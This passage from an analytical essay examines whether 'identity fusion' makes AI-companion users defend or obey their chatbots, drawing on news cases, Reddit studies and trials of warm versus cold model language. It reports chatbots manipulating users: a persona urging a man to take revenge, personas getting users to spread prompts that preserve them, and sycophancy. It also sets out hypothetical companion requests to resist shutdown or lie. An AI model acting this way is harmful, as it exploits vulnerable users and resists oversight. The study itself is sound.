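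Another fifth of the posts about updates dealt with money and emotional investment. One user, whose companion had been "in 4o", couldn't afford access and had applied for a 13-hour work shift "to earn the money and get my baby back". This is probably the clearest case of someone giving up time and comfort to keep a companion, though she expected to be talking to it again within a day. People also work long shifts to pay for a holiday or a flight to see someone they love, so her willingness to work one can be explained without fusion.

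James, a man from upstate New York who gave NPR only his middle name, came to believe ChatGPT was alive after discussing philosophy with it. He spent $900 on a computer system to free it from OpenAI, and kept the plan secret because he thought the company would shut the chatbot down if it found out. This fits fusion theory, which holds that people will defend a threatened target at their own expense. It could also have been an ordinary rescue, since people pay to save strangers and stray dogs without feeling at one with them. James began to doubt his belief when he read a newspaper article about a man with a similar experience. He now regards the episode as a delusion and helps run a support group for people coming out of such episodes.

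On this evidence, some users clearly defend their companions by protesting, organising and helping one another to preserve them. There is much less evidence that users make sacrifices for their companions. It consists of individual stories, and in nearly all of them the user was trying to get something back for herself.

### A death in Florida

One man threatened people because he believed a company had killed his AI persona, and he died soon afterwards. The New York Times (2025) made his story widely known in a report published on 13 June.

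Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old with a history of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, held long conversations with an AI persona he called Juliet and filled notebooks with them. His father told WPTV that he had been using AI to write a novel. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*, which summarises a newspaper's account, says that he became convinced OpenAI had "killed" Juliet and threatened the company's executives. On 25 April 2025, two police officers went to a home in Port St. Lucie after a report of domestic violence. Taylor charged at them with a butcher's knife and they shot him, according to the police chief, quoted in WPTV's *Police in Port St. Lucie fatally shoot man* (2025).

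The case cannot show that fusion leads to violence. Nobody measured whether Taylor was fused with Juliet, and his illness could have caused both his belief that OpenAI had killed her and his threats. Someone who believes a company has murdered a person may want revenge without being fused with the victim. The plot of Taylor's novel may also have shaped his beliefs about OpenAI.

The chatbot's messages are another possible cause. According to his father, quoted by the website Suggest, Juliet told the man she was in pain and wanted him to take revenge. Al-Sibai's *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman* describes replies that endorsed the man's wish for violence. A man in a severe crisis might have acted on such messages regardless of his bond with the persona. His final act also followed a domestic incident and was directed at police officers, so it's unclear to what extent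 he was defending Juliet at that point.

Journalists reported the case because it ended in a death. Nobody has counted the people who had a similar bond, lost the persona and harmed no one, so the size of the risk cannot be estimated from this case.

### Four other explanations

Grief, consumer anger, time already invested and loyalty to fellow users could each produce most of the behaviour in these cases, but each would require something different to satisfy the user. Suppose the company withdraws Eli, and Nora joins the protest.

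| If Nora is mainly moved by | What this explanation predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| Grief | She stays distressed even if nobody is to blame and nothing can be done |
| Consumer anger | A generous refund ends her protest |
| Time already invested | She protests in proportion to the work she put into Eli, however she feels about it, and stops if she can reuse the work |
| Loyalty to fellow users | She would protest even if her own companion were unaffected |
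| Fusion | She acts for Eli's sake when she will never talk to it again, and fights harder after a challenge to how she sees herself |

Grief is the best-supported explanation. Users themselves described their loss as bereavement, and experiments by De Freitas and colleagues show that imagining a colder companion is enough to make people expect to mourn. But grief alone doesn't explain why people organise petitions. Bereaved people don't usually campaign to get someone back, because they know it's impossible. Users of Replika and GPT-4o knew that the companies could reverse their decisions, and the companies did so in 2023 and 2025. Grief combined with a realistic hope of reversal would explain much of the protest without fusion.

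The 321 posts about refunds suggest consumer anger, as does the link Lai found between losing a choice and claiming rights. People make similar complaints when a social media site changes its layout. Consumer anger fits less well with the survey in which users expected to mourn their Replika more than a favourite app. It also can't explain why one member of the Reddit community paid the same company again to get GPT-4o back and was overjoyed at its return.

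The effect of time already invested is harder to separate from the effect of the bond itself. De Freitas and colleagues found that users with a greater financial commitment, judged by subscription type, mourned more when they felt that their companion had lost its identity. However, people who feel close to a companion are more likely to buy a long subscription, and they also spend more time with it. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes a 45-year-old woman who considers herself married to a persona called Lucian and is working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Anyone who talks to a persona that much has invested heavily in it, is probably attached to it and may be fused with it. To separate these effects, a study would need to find people who had spent many hours on a persona they didn't much care about, such as writers who built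 one for a client.

Some users are clearly loyal to one another. In the community that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, 19% of posts offered other members support and 11% argued for wider acceptance of AI relationships. One member compared the group to "an entire city". This loyalty may sometimes result from the conflict rather than cause it, since another member discovered the community through a hostile post during the switch to GPT-5. Public protest on X earns other users' approval, and the 381 people who wrote nearly four posts each may well have encouraged one another. But loyalty to the group doesn't explain the hardships people take on alone, such as the 13-hour shift that one woman applied for.

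A fused user would also grieve, resent the company, regret the lost hours and feel warmly towards others in the same position, so finding one of these motives doesn't rule out fusion. But fusion isn't needed to explain anything in the record so far, except perhaps the $900. The forums are also a poor place to look for it. The Reddit community bans discussion of whether AI is conscious, which discourages members from saying that a companion has interests of its own or that they are protecting it for its own sake.

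The prediction about challenges to the self is the most useful of the five because the other explanations don't imply it. Researchers could test it by adapting the 2009 experiments with unexpected praise. They would recruit several hundred companion users, measure their fusion, closeness, grief and hours of use, and give half of them feedback that doesn't fit how they see themselves. Each participant would then decide how much of a real £15 payment to give up to have the persona preserved where they couldn't reach it, and the researchers would have to actually store it. If the feedback made highly fused users give up more money but didn't affect the others, the result would be hard to explain by grief, anger, lost hours or group loyalty. If the feedback made no difference, or if closeness and grief predicted the amounts as well as fusion did, there would be little reason to describe these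 users as fused.

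## Does fusion make users obey an AI?

Defending an AI and obeying it can look the same. If an AI companion, Eli, asks its user Nora to sign a petition against its shutdown, she is obeying it only if she signs because it asked. If she signs to protect Eli, she is defending it, and she might have signed just as readily after reading about the shutdown in the news.

Users who defend a companion can make it harder for a company to change or withdraw it, but users who obey one would also do things unrelated to its survival. Their actions could then serve almost any purpose if the model were faulty or someone had tampered with it.

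### Devotion without orders

Fusion theory gives a clear reason to expect fused users to defend an AI, but little reason to expect them to obey it. Because the personal self stays active, fused people look for ways to help the target instead of waiting for instructions. For example, nobody ordered the Spaniards in the trolley studies to jump. Swann and colleagues also think that a strongly fused person may abandon a group that changes its policies or beliefs, citing the Protestant Reformation and the split in the IRA. On this view, people may defy a cause's leaders out of devotion to the cause. These historical examples illustrate the idea but don't test it, since nobody measured, for instance, how fused Luther's followers were.

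Some of the evidence on unusual fusion targets has no bearing on obedience, because the targets, such as freedom and Cecil the lion, can't make requests. An AI companion can, and in that respect it is more like a political leader.

People also obey those they have no bond with. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 men gave what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level, because a researcher they had just met told them to continue. A user who follows an AI's instructions may not be fused with it. Swann and colleagues cite Milgram to show that people are bad at predicting how well they will resist social pressure. If so, asking users whether they would obey an AI is a poor way to find out.

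### What would Trump's supporters do for him?

The main evidence on leaders comes from seven studies of fusion with Donald Trump that Kunst, Dovidio and Thomsen ran between the 2016 election and 2019, reported in *Fusion with political leaders predicts willingness to persecute immigrants and political opponents* (2019). They surveyed self-described Republicans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, according to the Yale Daily News (Taranto, 2019).

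In the first two studies, Republicans who were more fused with Trump were more willing to persecute Muslims violently, even after the researchers accounted for other established predictors. In the third, relative deprivation (a sense of being unfairly worse off than others) increased fusion with Trump, which in turn increased willingness to challenge election results with violence. The fourth followed people over time and found that fusion with Trump rose after he won and predicted later willingness to persecute immigrants.

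In the last three studies, the researchers tried to separate fusion with Trump from related loyalties. Fusion with Trump predicted willingness to persecute Iranians independently of identification with him. It also predicted willingness to persecute immigrants and, even after the researchers accounted for fusion with Trump's followers, willingness to personally protect the US border from a migrant caravan.

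Supporters could easily decide on their own to guard a border or contest an election. The persecution results may come closer to obedience, because Kunst, in Taranto's article, spoke of what people intended to do if Republicans asked. But none of the seven results comes from comparing supporters who had received a request from Trump with supporters who had not. People fused with Trump probably share many of his views on immigration, so they may have welcomed the request. A better test of obedience would have Trump ask for something his supporters disliked.

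Taranto also quotes John Dovidio, the paper's senior author, as saying that people sometimes "lose our personal identity" and immerse it in someone else's image. That would make obedience easier to explain, but it contradicts the idea that a fused person's own self stays active. The two descriptions may apply to different followers, and a high fusion score doesn't show which one applies to a given person.

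More recent work suggests that people support leaders in a different way than they support values. Feigin, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *When the target matters*, surveyed Spaniards about their country, a leader of their choice or a value, and then randomly assigned Jewish Israelis to answer about a group, a leader or a value. People who were more fused with any of these were more willing to fight for it. However, only fusion with groups and leaders was associated with approval of violence in the target's defence, and this approval helped explain the willingness to fight for them.

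If Nora relates to Eli as people relate to a leader, she might therefore approve of violence on its behalf more readily than if Eli stood for an idea. But these questions, too, were about defence. The study in Israel randomly assigned which target people answered about, not how fused they were, so it doesn't show that fusion caused their approval.

### When the target does wrong

A fused person might refuse an order that betrays whatever drew them to the target, but only if they recognise the betrayal. In *Tribalism can corrupt*, Ashokkumar, Galaif and Swann (2019) asked why people denounce some immoral group members and protect others. According to Swann and colleagues' summary, strongly fused people were willing to hide damaging information about their group by unethical means, such as tampering with evidence. They also cite studies in which people fused with their country or religion were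 more willing to deny its wrongdoing, and people fused with a position on guns or abortion were more willing to censor online comments opposing it.

None of this requires an order, but it weakens the theory's reason to expect that fused people will refuse bad orders. If Eli told Nora to stop seeing her sister, Nora might decide that Eli had noticed something she had missed. Or she might blame the company's programming, as the Replika user did after the violent scene, and go on trusting Eli.

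A leader can also influence what fused followers believe. In *The Power of Trump's Big Lie*, Moniz and Swann surveyed Trump supporters three times around the 2020 election. The more fused with him they were beforehand, the more firmly they later believed his false claim that fraud had cost him the election. Believing it then deepened their fusion. According to the *Appendix for "The Power of Trump's Big Lie"*, the sample shrank from 402 people to 284 and then 130, and the average age rose from 46 to 54, so those who remained may not represent the original sample. Supporters also heard the claim from many sources besides Trump.

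Claims about danger may be especially effective, because fusion most often leads to violence under threat. Swann and colleagues report that fusion with Trump predicted willingness to persecute people, particularly among supporters who felt the United States was under threat. After prosecutors charged him with several crimes, Trump told supporters, "They're coming after you." The psychology news site PsyPost describes research in which people with a strong personal connection to Trump were more likely to see the opposing party as an existential threat.

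This suggests that an AI companion could influence a user without commanding her. If Eli tells Nora that the company is hurting it and she believes this, she may work out for herself what to do. She would still be defending Eli, but for a reason Eli gave her.

### Who acts on Claude's advice?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied people handing their judgement to an AI. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a user coming to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't truly their own, or act against their own values.

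To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on several measures. More than 95% of its grades were within one step of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-step scale, since "moderate" and "severe" would count as agreement.

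Three of the measures concern the user's relationship with the AI. The rates in the table come from a summary by Anthropic.

| Measure | What counted as severe | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | A strong bond in which the user's identity is enmeshed with the AI | 1 in 1,200 conversations |
| Reliance and dependency | The user can't function without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as a sovereign or divine authority | 1 in 3,900 |

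These are shares of conversations, so they don't show how many users were involved. One very attached person could account for dozens.

None of the three measures tests for fusion. "Enmeshed" differs from fused, though the terms sound similar. A fused person still knows who she is, while the study's example of severe attachment is "I don't know who I am without you". The authority measure also picked up behavior other than obedience. Of 539 conversations that the model flagged on it, the largest share had users treating the AI as an expert or mentor. In the next largest share, the roles were reversed, and users made the AI call them "Master" or act as their servant. Some of the rest were role-play.

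The researchers also looked for signs that the risk had become real. For actions, a typical sign was that a user sent a message drafted by Claude and then regretted it. Such signs appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, appeared in 0.048%.

Among conversations with at least moderate risk, these signs became more common as attachment, dependency or authority projection became more severe. Attachment and authority projection had the strongest associations. This suggests that users with a strong bond to an AI are more likely to follow its lead in ways that harm them.

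But the same model graded both the bond and its apparent consequences from the same conversation. Someone who spends all night discussing a break-up with Claude has more chances to reveal both that she is attached to it and that she sent the message it wrote. The study also can't detect most compliance, because it looks for regret or other signs of harm within a single conversation. It misses people who followed advice happily and people who regretted it later without telling Claude.

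The regrets don't sound much like fusion. Users wrote "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". If they had been acting from an active personal self, they would be less likely to disown what they had done.

Most of these users had also asked for direction, with questions such as "what should I do?" Anthropic concludes that people gave up their judgement voluntarily. The AIs gave direct commands less often than they wrote finished scripts or made decisions for the user. Someone who asks an AI to write a message and sends it to a boyfriend is depending on the AI, but is not carrying out the AI's own wishes.

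One group of about 50 cases comes closer to defence. These users had come to believe various false or distorted claims, including some about AI consciousness and corporate abuse. Some cancelled subscriptions or prepared public announcements. Sharma and colleagues published only a summary of the group, so it isn't clear whether the users who cancelled were the ones who believed the company was abusing an AI.

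### Users who spread messages for their personas

Some users seem to carry out an AI's wishes. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes Reddit users whose accounts filled with material written by a chatbot persona, usually one running on GPT-4o. The cases became common in April 2025. Typically, a user announced that their AI had "awakened", then posted a long manifesto on its behalf. Their earlier interests disappeared from the account, and eventually the AI wrote almost every comment.

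Many of these pairs then started a project. They circulated "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and made "spores", files for recreating a particular persona later. They also set up forums and websites, campaigned for AI rights, and wrote texts meant to reach the training data of future models. Lopez thinks that the personas persuaded users to do this and that most of them harmed their users, chiefly by reinforcing false beliefs, and therefore compares them to parasites.

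Some details resemble fusion. Users called themselves and their persona a "dyad", and personas often gave the user the title "Flamebearer", where the flame was the AI's self-awareness. A user who thinks she carries the flame and that her files will keep the persona alive believes she makes it strong. Few companion users in the interview studies expressed that belief so clearly.

Lopez's evidence is one observer's reading of public posts. Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, by hand, but was searching for this pattern, so the article can't show how common it is. Lopez names heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group can't establish that these were more common than among other Reddit users. Lopez also found only a few transcripts of the conversations in which the projects began, so it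 is often impossible to tell whether the persona or the user proposed a project. Some users had started with a seed prompt because they wanted an awakened AI.

A commenter on the article objected that it said too little about what the users believed. If someone thinks a sentient being is in trouble, posting its messages is a kind of humanitarian aid, however misguided. Lopez agreed that the users acted mostly out of altruism and curiosity, but added that the personas had also inflated their sense of importance. Neither explanation requires obedience. Users who wanted to help an endangered being would have a reason to post even if it had never asked them to.

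Lopez was surprised to find that sexual or romantic role-play with an AI did not seem to make people more likely to be drawn in, though the relationship often became romantic later. If that is right, users of companion apps may not be at special risk. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, discusses what the comparison with parasites would predict. Until someone tests such predictions, the cases are better evidence that users will publish on an AI's behalf than of why they do.

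### Three requests from Eli

Suppose the company plans to shut Eli down, and Eli asks Nora to oppose the decision in public. A week later, Eli asks her to tell her friend Maya that she is ill, so that she can stay home and talk to it.

| If Nora is mainly | When Eli asks her to oppose the shutdown | When Eli asks her to lie to Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Fused with Eli | She does, and had probably begun before it asked | She decides for herself, and may refuse if honesty is part of what she values in Eli |
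| Trusting of Eli's expertise | She does if she thinks Eli understands the issue better than the company does | She refuses, because knowing about tax or medicine doesn't make Eli an authority on her friendships |
| Dependent on Eli | She does, unless she can get the same help elsewhere | She lies if she fears that Eli will otherwise stop helping her |

These predictions are inferences. On the lie, dependence gives Nora a stronger reason to comply than fusion does.

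The prediction for fusion changes if the lie would protect Eli. Suppose Maya is a journalist who asks whether Eli has ever given Nora dangerous advice. Eli has, and an honest answer would speed up the shutdown. The research on cover-ups suggests that a fused Nora might well lie, perhaps before Eli said anything about it. So even a lie told for Eli's benefit wouldn't show that she obeys Eli.

A third request would distinguish obedience from defense more clearly. Eli tells Nora that it accepts the shutdown and asks her to stop protesting. She stops if she is obeying Eli, but if she is defending it, she has a reason to continue, as a soldier might go back for a wounded friend who had told him to run.

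To test this, researchers could measure users' fusion, closeness and dependence, then tell all of them that their companion is due to be shut down. The companion would ask one group for help, ask a second to accept the shutdown, and not mention it to a third. If users did whatever the companion asked, the first group would protest most and the second least. If highly fused users protested about equally in all three groups, they would be responding to the danger to the companion rather than to its request. Dependent users might also protest for their own sake, even when asked not to, so researchers would need to measure dependence separately. Measuring reliance on AI advice, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial, would not test whether users obey an AI in this way, because advice usually serves the user's purposes rather than the AI's.

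The evidence that fusion would make users obey an AI is currently much weaker than the evidence that it would make them defend one. In research that doesn't involve AI, the evidence for defence comes from a meta-analysis of 90 studies and from experiments that raised fusion, while the evidence for obedience comes mainly from studies of one politician's supporters, who may have wanted to do what they said they would do anyway. Users have publicly defended their AI companions, though nobody has shown that fusion was the reason. The signs of obedience to AI are mostly cases in which people followed advice they had asked for or published messages for a being they thought needed help. The more plausible danger is that a companion convinces a fused user it is under threat, because she might then do much of what an obedient user would do without taking orders from it.

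## Can a model's language raise or lower fusion?

A company can change how a companion talks far more easily than it can change who its users are. If certain language makes people more likely to fuse with a companion, the company could avoid or exploit that language. Researchers have run large trials in which people talked for days or weeks to chatbots that behaved in different ways, but they measured closeness, sadness at parting and dependence rather than fusion. The trials show which language changes feelings that resemble fusion, so any conclusion about fusion itself is an inference.

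The two trials by Kirk and colleagues are the most informative. They varied relationship-seeking language, in which a model shows personality and humour, claims feelings and experiences of its own, gradually reveals things about itself, and signals that it is invested in the user.

### Adding warmth by arithmetic

As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. If *h* stands for the activations and *v* for the vector, the model continues from

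*h* + λ*v*

where λ is the dose. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 it receives one full copy of the vector and is at its most relationship-seeking, and at −1 the researchers subtract a copy, which makes it cold and formal.

Kirk and colleagues found the vector using nearly 16,000 training examples, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first reply more likely and subtracting it made the second more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and checked with 297 people that the model seemed steadily warmer as the vector's strength increased and that its replies still made sense.

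Suppose Nora writes that her manager has criticised her report. At −1, the model might tell her to list the criticisms and revise each section. At +0.5, it might say that this sounds rough and ask which comment stung. At +1, it might say it had been upset for her all afternoon. These replies are invented, but they show that several features of a reply can change at once.

The researchers could have prompted a model to be warm, but users can undo such instructions. In simulated conversations, when a user asked a prompted model to be less friendly, its relationship-seeking score fell by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of strongly steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point. Outside a trial, users therefore partly choose how warm their companion is, so a survey finding that attached users have warm companions couldn't show whether the warmth or the attachment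 came first.

### Four weeks of warm or cold conversation

In the main trial, which began with 2,028 British adults, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered some of the same questions.

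The table compares people who had the two warm versions with people who had the two cold ones. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold | How it relates to fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 | A friend need not be part of the self |
| Feeling connected to and understood by it | +10.34 | Feeling understood is a proposed cause of fusion |
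| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 | A sign of attachment |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 | Could concern any AI |
| Relying on it or wanting its help between sessions | +2.71 | A sign of dependence |
| Finding it helpful | +0.22 (no reliable difference) | None |

Because the researchers assigned the doses at random, the language must have caused these differences. Most are modest, and even with the largest, the average participant saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend.

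The result on feeling understood is the most relevant to fusion, given the Spanish experiments on self-verification. This feeling faded by an average of 1.70 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer models. At these rates, the gap between warm and cold models would have narrowed by about two points over the four weekly surveys, so most of it remained. Still, if a bond were slowly turning into fusion, users would presumably feel better understood as the weeks passed.

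Sadness at parting, by contrast, rose by 1.92 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the model and a paid task that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. Losing the task may explain part of the overall rise, but it can't explain the difference between warm and cold models, since everyone faced the same loss.

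Liking, attachment and the sense of having a friend all peaked at a dose of about +0.5, and people reacted less well to the warmest model. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking language was increasing. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.27, between the ordinary Llama model and the dose with the strongest effects.

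After a month, people who used warm models were more inclined than those who used cold ones to believe that AI systems really are conscious (+4.93 points). This belief kept rising with the dose instead of peaking in the middle. It could matter for reciprocal strength, since a user who thinks an AI has feelings has more reason to think she can help it. The dose that best persuades people that they make an AI strong might therefore be higher than the dose they like best. The trial didn't ask people whether they believed they made the AI strong, so this is a guess.

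### One more person in twenty

Averages don't show how individuals changed, so Kirk and colleagues also compared each participant's "liking" (how likeable and engaging they found the model) with their "wanting" (how sad they were when conversations ended). For 23.4% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming.

People with warm models were more likely to fit this pattern (odds ratio 1.32). If 21% of people with cold models fitted it, their odds would be 0.266 (21 ÷ 79). Multiplying by 1.32 gives odds of 0.351 for people with warm models, which is a risk of 26% (0.351 ÷ 1.351). With that increase of five percentage points, on average 20 people would have to use a warm model instead of a cold one for one more person to show the pattern (1 ÷ 0.05). This figure, which epidemiologists call the number needed to harm, fell to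 12 when the researchers compared warm models used for personal conversations with cold models used for political ones.

"Harm" is a strong word for this pattern, which depends on the direction two ratings moved. Someone who became slightly sadder at parting and liked the model slightly less would seem to count. The pattern also describes dependence better than fusion. A fused user might well fight for a companion she has come to find tiresome, as people do for their relatives, but wanting more conversations is not a sign that a user would fight for it.

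### Does it help if the model knows you?

Two trials have found that a model's memory has little effect, although some companion users say it makes them feel known. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 84% of participants whose model had a memory noticed that it was personalised. Memory made them see the model as slightly more of a friend (+2.98 points), but made no difference to most other outcomes. Participants also found warm models more personalised than cold ones, even when the models remembered nothing, so a friendly manner may give people some of the feeling of being remembered.

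*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of personal knowledge more directly. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing their relationships with a chatbot, on topics such as setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation. One group's chatbot received summaries of their previous sessions, and another group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and values. The remaining chatbots received no information about their users.

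After each session, participants rated closeness on the seven-point IOS scale of overlapping circles. Ratings rose by about 0.15 points per session, or a little over half a point across the five days. They rose equally in all three groups, and average closeness was almost identical, at 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the profile. Every participant had repeated sessions, so the trial can't show whether the conversations caused the rise or whether people gave higher answers as the questions became familiar.

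People noticed the personalisation. Those in both personalised groups agreed much more than the others that the chatbot tailored its replies and seemed to know them. But they felt no closer to it than the others did, which counts against the idea that a companion can build a bond just by collecting facts about its user.

The study by Akbulut and colleagues is weaker evidence against self-verification, because a chatbot can know that Nora has a sister and dislikes her job without seeing her as she sees herself. They also told all their chatbots not to heighten the emotional tone, because one had done so in a pilot study. Personal knowledge might have a greater effect when a model uses it warmly.

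One unplanned result was that, after the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the others to act on the chatbot's advice, even though the chatbots with a memory had nothing to remember that day. Akbulut and colleagues note that the groups' chatbots had different hidden instructions about how to talk, which may explain the result.

### Does a warmer voice create more dependence?

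Evidence from spoken conversation doesn't clearly support the idea that warmth strengthens every kind of bond. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive in tone and content. They also randomised whether conversations were personal, non-personal or on any topic.

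Emotional dependence, the outcome closest to attachment, covered distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on this five-point scale than those who typed, and those with the neutral voice scored 0.07 lower. If expressive language increased dependence, the engaging voice should have raised these scores.

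This is weak evidence. The differences are tiny, and dependence was already close to the bottom of the scale after the first week (1.45, where the minimum was 1). The trial also had no engaging text version, so it can't fully separate the effect of what the chatbot said from the effect of hearing it speak. People talked to the engaging voice for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Because the analysis compares people with equal usage, it leaves out any dependence that the voice caused by keeping them talking.

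That could matter because people who used the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so dependence may have increased their use, as well as use increasing their dependence.

Personal conversations also had mixed effects. Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence after personal conversations than after open-ended ones, while Kirk and colleagues found that talking about personal matters rather than politics raised reliance by 8.61 points. These comparisons aren't equivalent, because people who can choose any topic may talk about whatever matters most to them. Neither trial suggests that a company could reliably prevent a strong bond by steering users away from personal subjects. In Fang's trial, dependence rose more steeply with daily use in non-personal conversations than in open-ended ones.

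### Five things Eli might say

Fusion theory points to more specific language than "warm" or "engaging". The examples in the table are invented.

| Language | What Eli might say | Why it might matter | Evidence from people | Tested separately in the AI trials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared "we" | "We've never been quitters." | Suggests oneness | Fused writers use words for self and group more interchangeably | No |
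| Kin terms | "You're my sister in all but blood." | Family feeling contributes to fusion | Reminders of shared traits strengthened family feeling in people already fused | No |
| Affirming the user's self-view | "You'd rather be blunt than liked." | Self-verification | Experiments raised fusion with Spain | Partly, through personal knowledge |
| Claims of needing the user | "I'm stronger because of you." | Reciprocal strength | Fusion questionnaires measure the belief | No |
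| A common threat | "They want to keep us apart." | Threat can turn fusion into defence | Fused people endorsed more fighting after imagining an attack | No |

A relationship-seeking model may have produced several of these phrases, but the steering vector changed many features of its language at once, so nobody knows which feature was responsible for the effects.

"We" has at least two meanings in a chat. "We could move the second paragraph" describes a shared task, and an office assistant might say it often. If a companion, Eli, tells its user, Nora, "We've never been quitters," it implies that they share a character. Only the second use implies oneness, and a trial that only counted pronouns wouldn't distinguish the two. The evidence linking pronouns to fusion also comes from what people write about their own groups. Nora's own "we" may be a sign of fusion, but hearing it from Eli won't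 necessarily cause fusion.

Kin terms could have an effect by suggesting that Eli and Nora share some essence. People do seem drawn to a chatbot by another kind of similarity. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions based on shared psychological traits*, Murphy, De obeso and colleagues (2026) report that people affiliate with a model whose language presents a psychology like their own. The study's supplement, by Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, contains prompts that told the model to act like a person with or without anxiety, so the study does test how a model's language affects people. However, affiliation is much weaker than fusion, and an anxious user may simply prefer to talk to someone who seems to understand anxiety.

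Self-verification depends on accuracy rather than praise. Warm models may be bad at it, because the steering vector also increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a wider range than participants in the main trial encountered. Participants may have felt more understood partly because the model agreed with them.

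An AI's claims that it needs its users could lead them to believe that they make it strong, a belief users seldom express. Such claims might also backfire, since the drop in appeal at the highest dose suggests that people have limited patience with software that professes strong feelings.

Talk of a common threat would probably work differently from the other four, because a threat can make people more likely to defend a companion without making them more fused with it. If Nora signed a petition after Eli told her that the company wanted to separate them, her fusion might not have changed.

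### Can colder language lower it?

The figures comparing warm models with cold ones don't show how far coldness reduced attachment below the level an ordinary chatbot would produce. A six-point gap could mean that warmth added six points, that coldness removed six, or that each contributed part. Kirk and colleagues chose this comparison because users could easily change the unsteered model's behaviour, which made it a less dependable baseline.

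People do seem able to get used to cold language. After the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because ratings of the warm models fell and partly because ratings of the cold ones rose. A company that tested a colder persona for only a day might wrongly conclude that users would never accept it. But these participants were paid to come back, and paying customers who disliked a persona might leave before they got used to it.

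At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and that they could either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, yet 44% chose to do it, compared with 28% of people who had only one session. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest model, perhaps because they were curious how it would respond.

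Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses. Only 42% felt more positive towards it, compared with 60% to 68% at the other doses. These answers don't show whether people's general mood got worse. About 1,820 people finished the trial, and with five groups of roughly equal size, the 15.8% probably represents only about 25 people.

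Cold language at an emotional moment made some people think less of the AI. This is the trial's closest evidence that language can weaken a bond, but it also shows that coldness can feel like a rebuff even to someone the model has never treated warmly. A user who was already fused with a companion might react to sudden coldness by blaming the company and defending the companion she remembers. The trial's participants all started with a new chatbot, so it provides little evidence about weakening an established bond.

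Fusion theory suggests a gentler way to lower fusion than making the companion cold. If fusion requires reciprocal strength, a companion could stay friendly but avoid giving the user a role in its survival or growth. When Nora says that Eli got her through a hard week, Eli could reply, "You did the difficult part, and I'm glad it went well." If she worries about leaving Eli alone, it could tell her that nothing happens to it while she is away. This should preserve more warmth than a dose of −1 does. But it might fail, because people can easily come to love a modest, undemanding friend.

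### Why closeness and sadness aren't enough

The IOS scores are a good reason not to treat the rise in closeness or sadness as a small amount of fusion. Participants in the five-day trial averaged about 4.2 out of 7, while the social users of AI in Sahandi and Banks's data averaged 3.46. If the scale measured fusion, these averages would mean that people fused more strongly with an assigned advice bot in less than a week than social users did with companions they chose. More likely, an intimate conversation about their relationships leads people to choose circles that are closer together for a while. Kirk and colleagues also drew on the IOS scale when they designed their weekly questions, but they report no separate result for it.

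The problem with separation distress is different because people can feel it without being fused. It is one of four signs of attachment in attachment theory, according to a summary of De Freitas's work by Harvard D3, an institute that studies digital technology. The other three are wanting to stay near someone, turning to them for comfort, and feeling secure enough because of them to explore the world. A person can show all four without feeling that the other is part of her or that she makes the other stronger.

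Fusion may not cause much distress at an ordinary parting. Someone fused with Spain doesn't usually grieve when her plane leaves Madrid, because she still feels at one with it when she is away, but she might be furious if another country invaded it. Similarly, if Nora is fused with Eli, she could close the app calmly each night and still give up a great deal to stop the company from deleting Eli.

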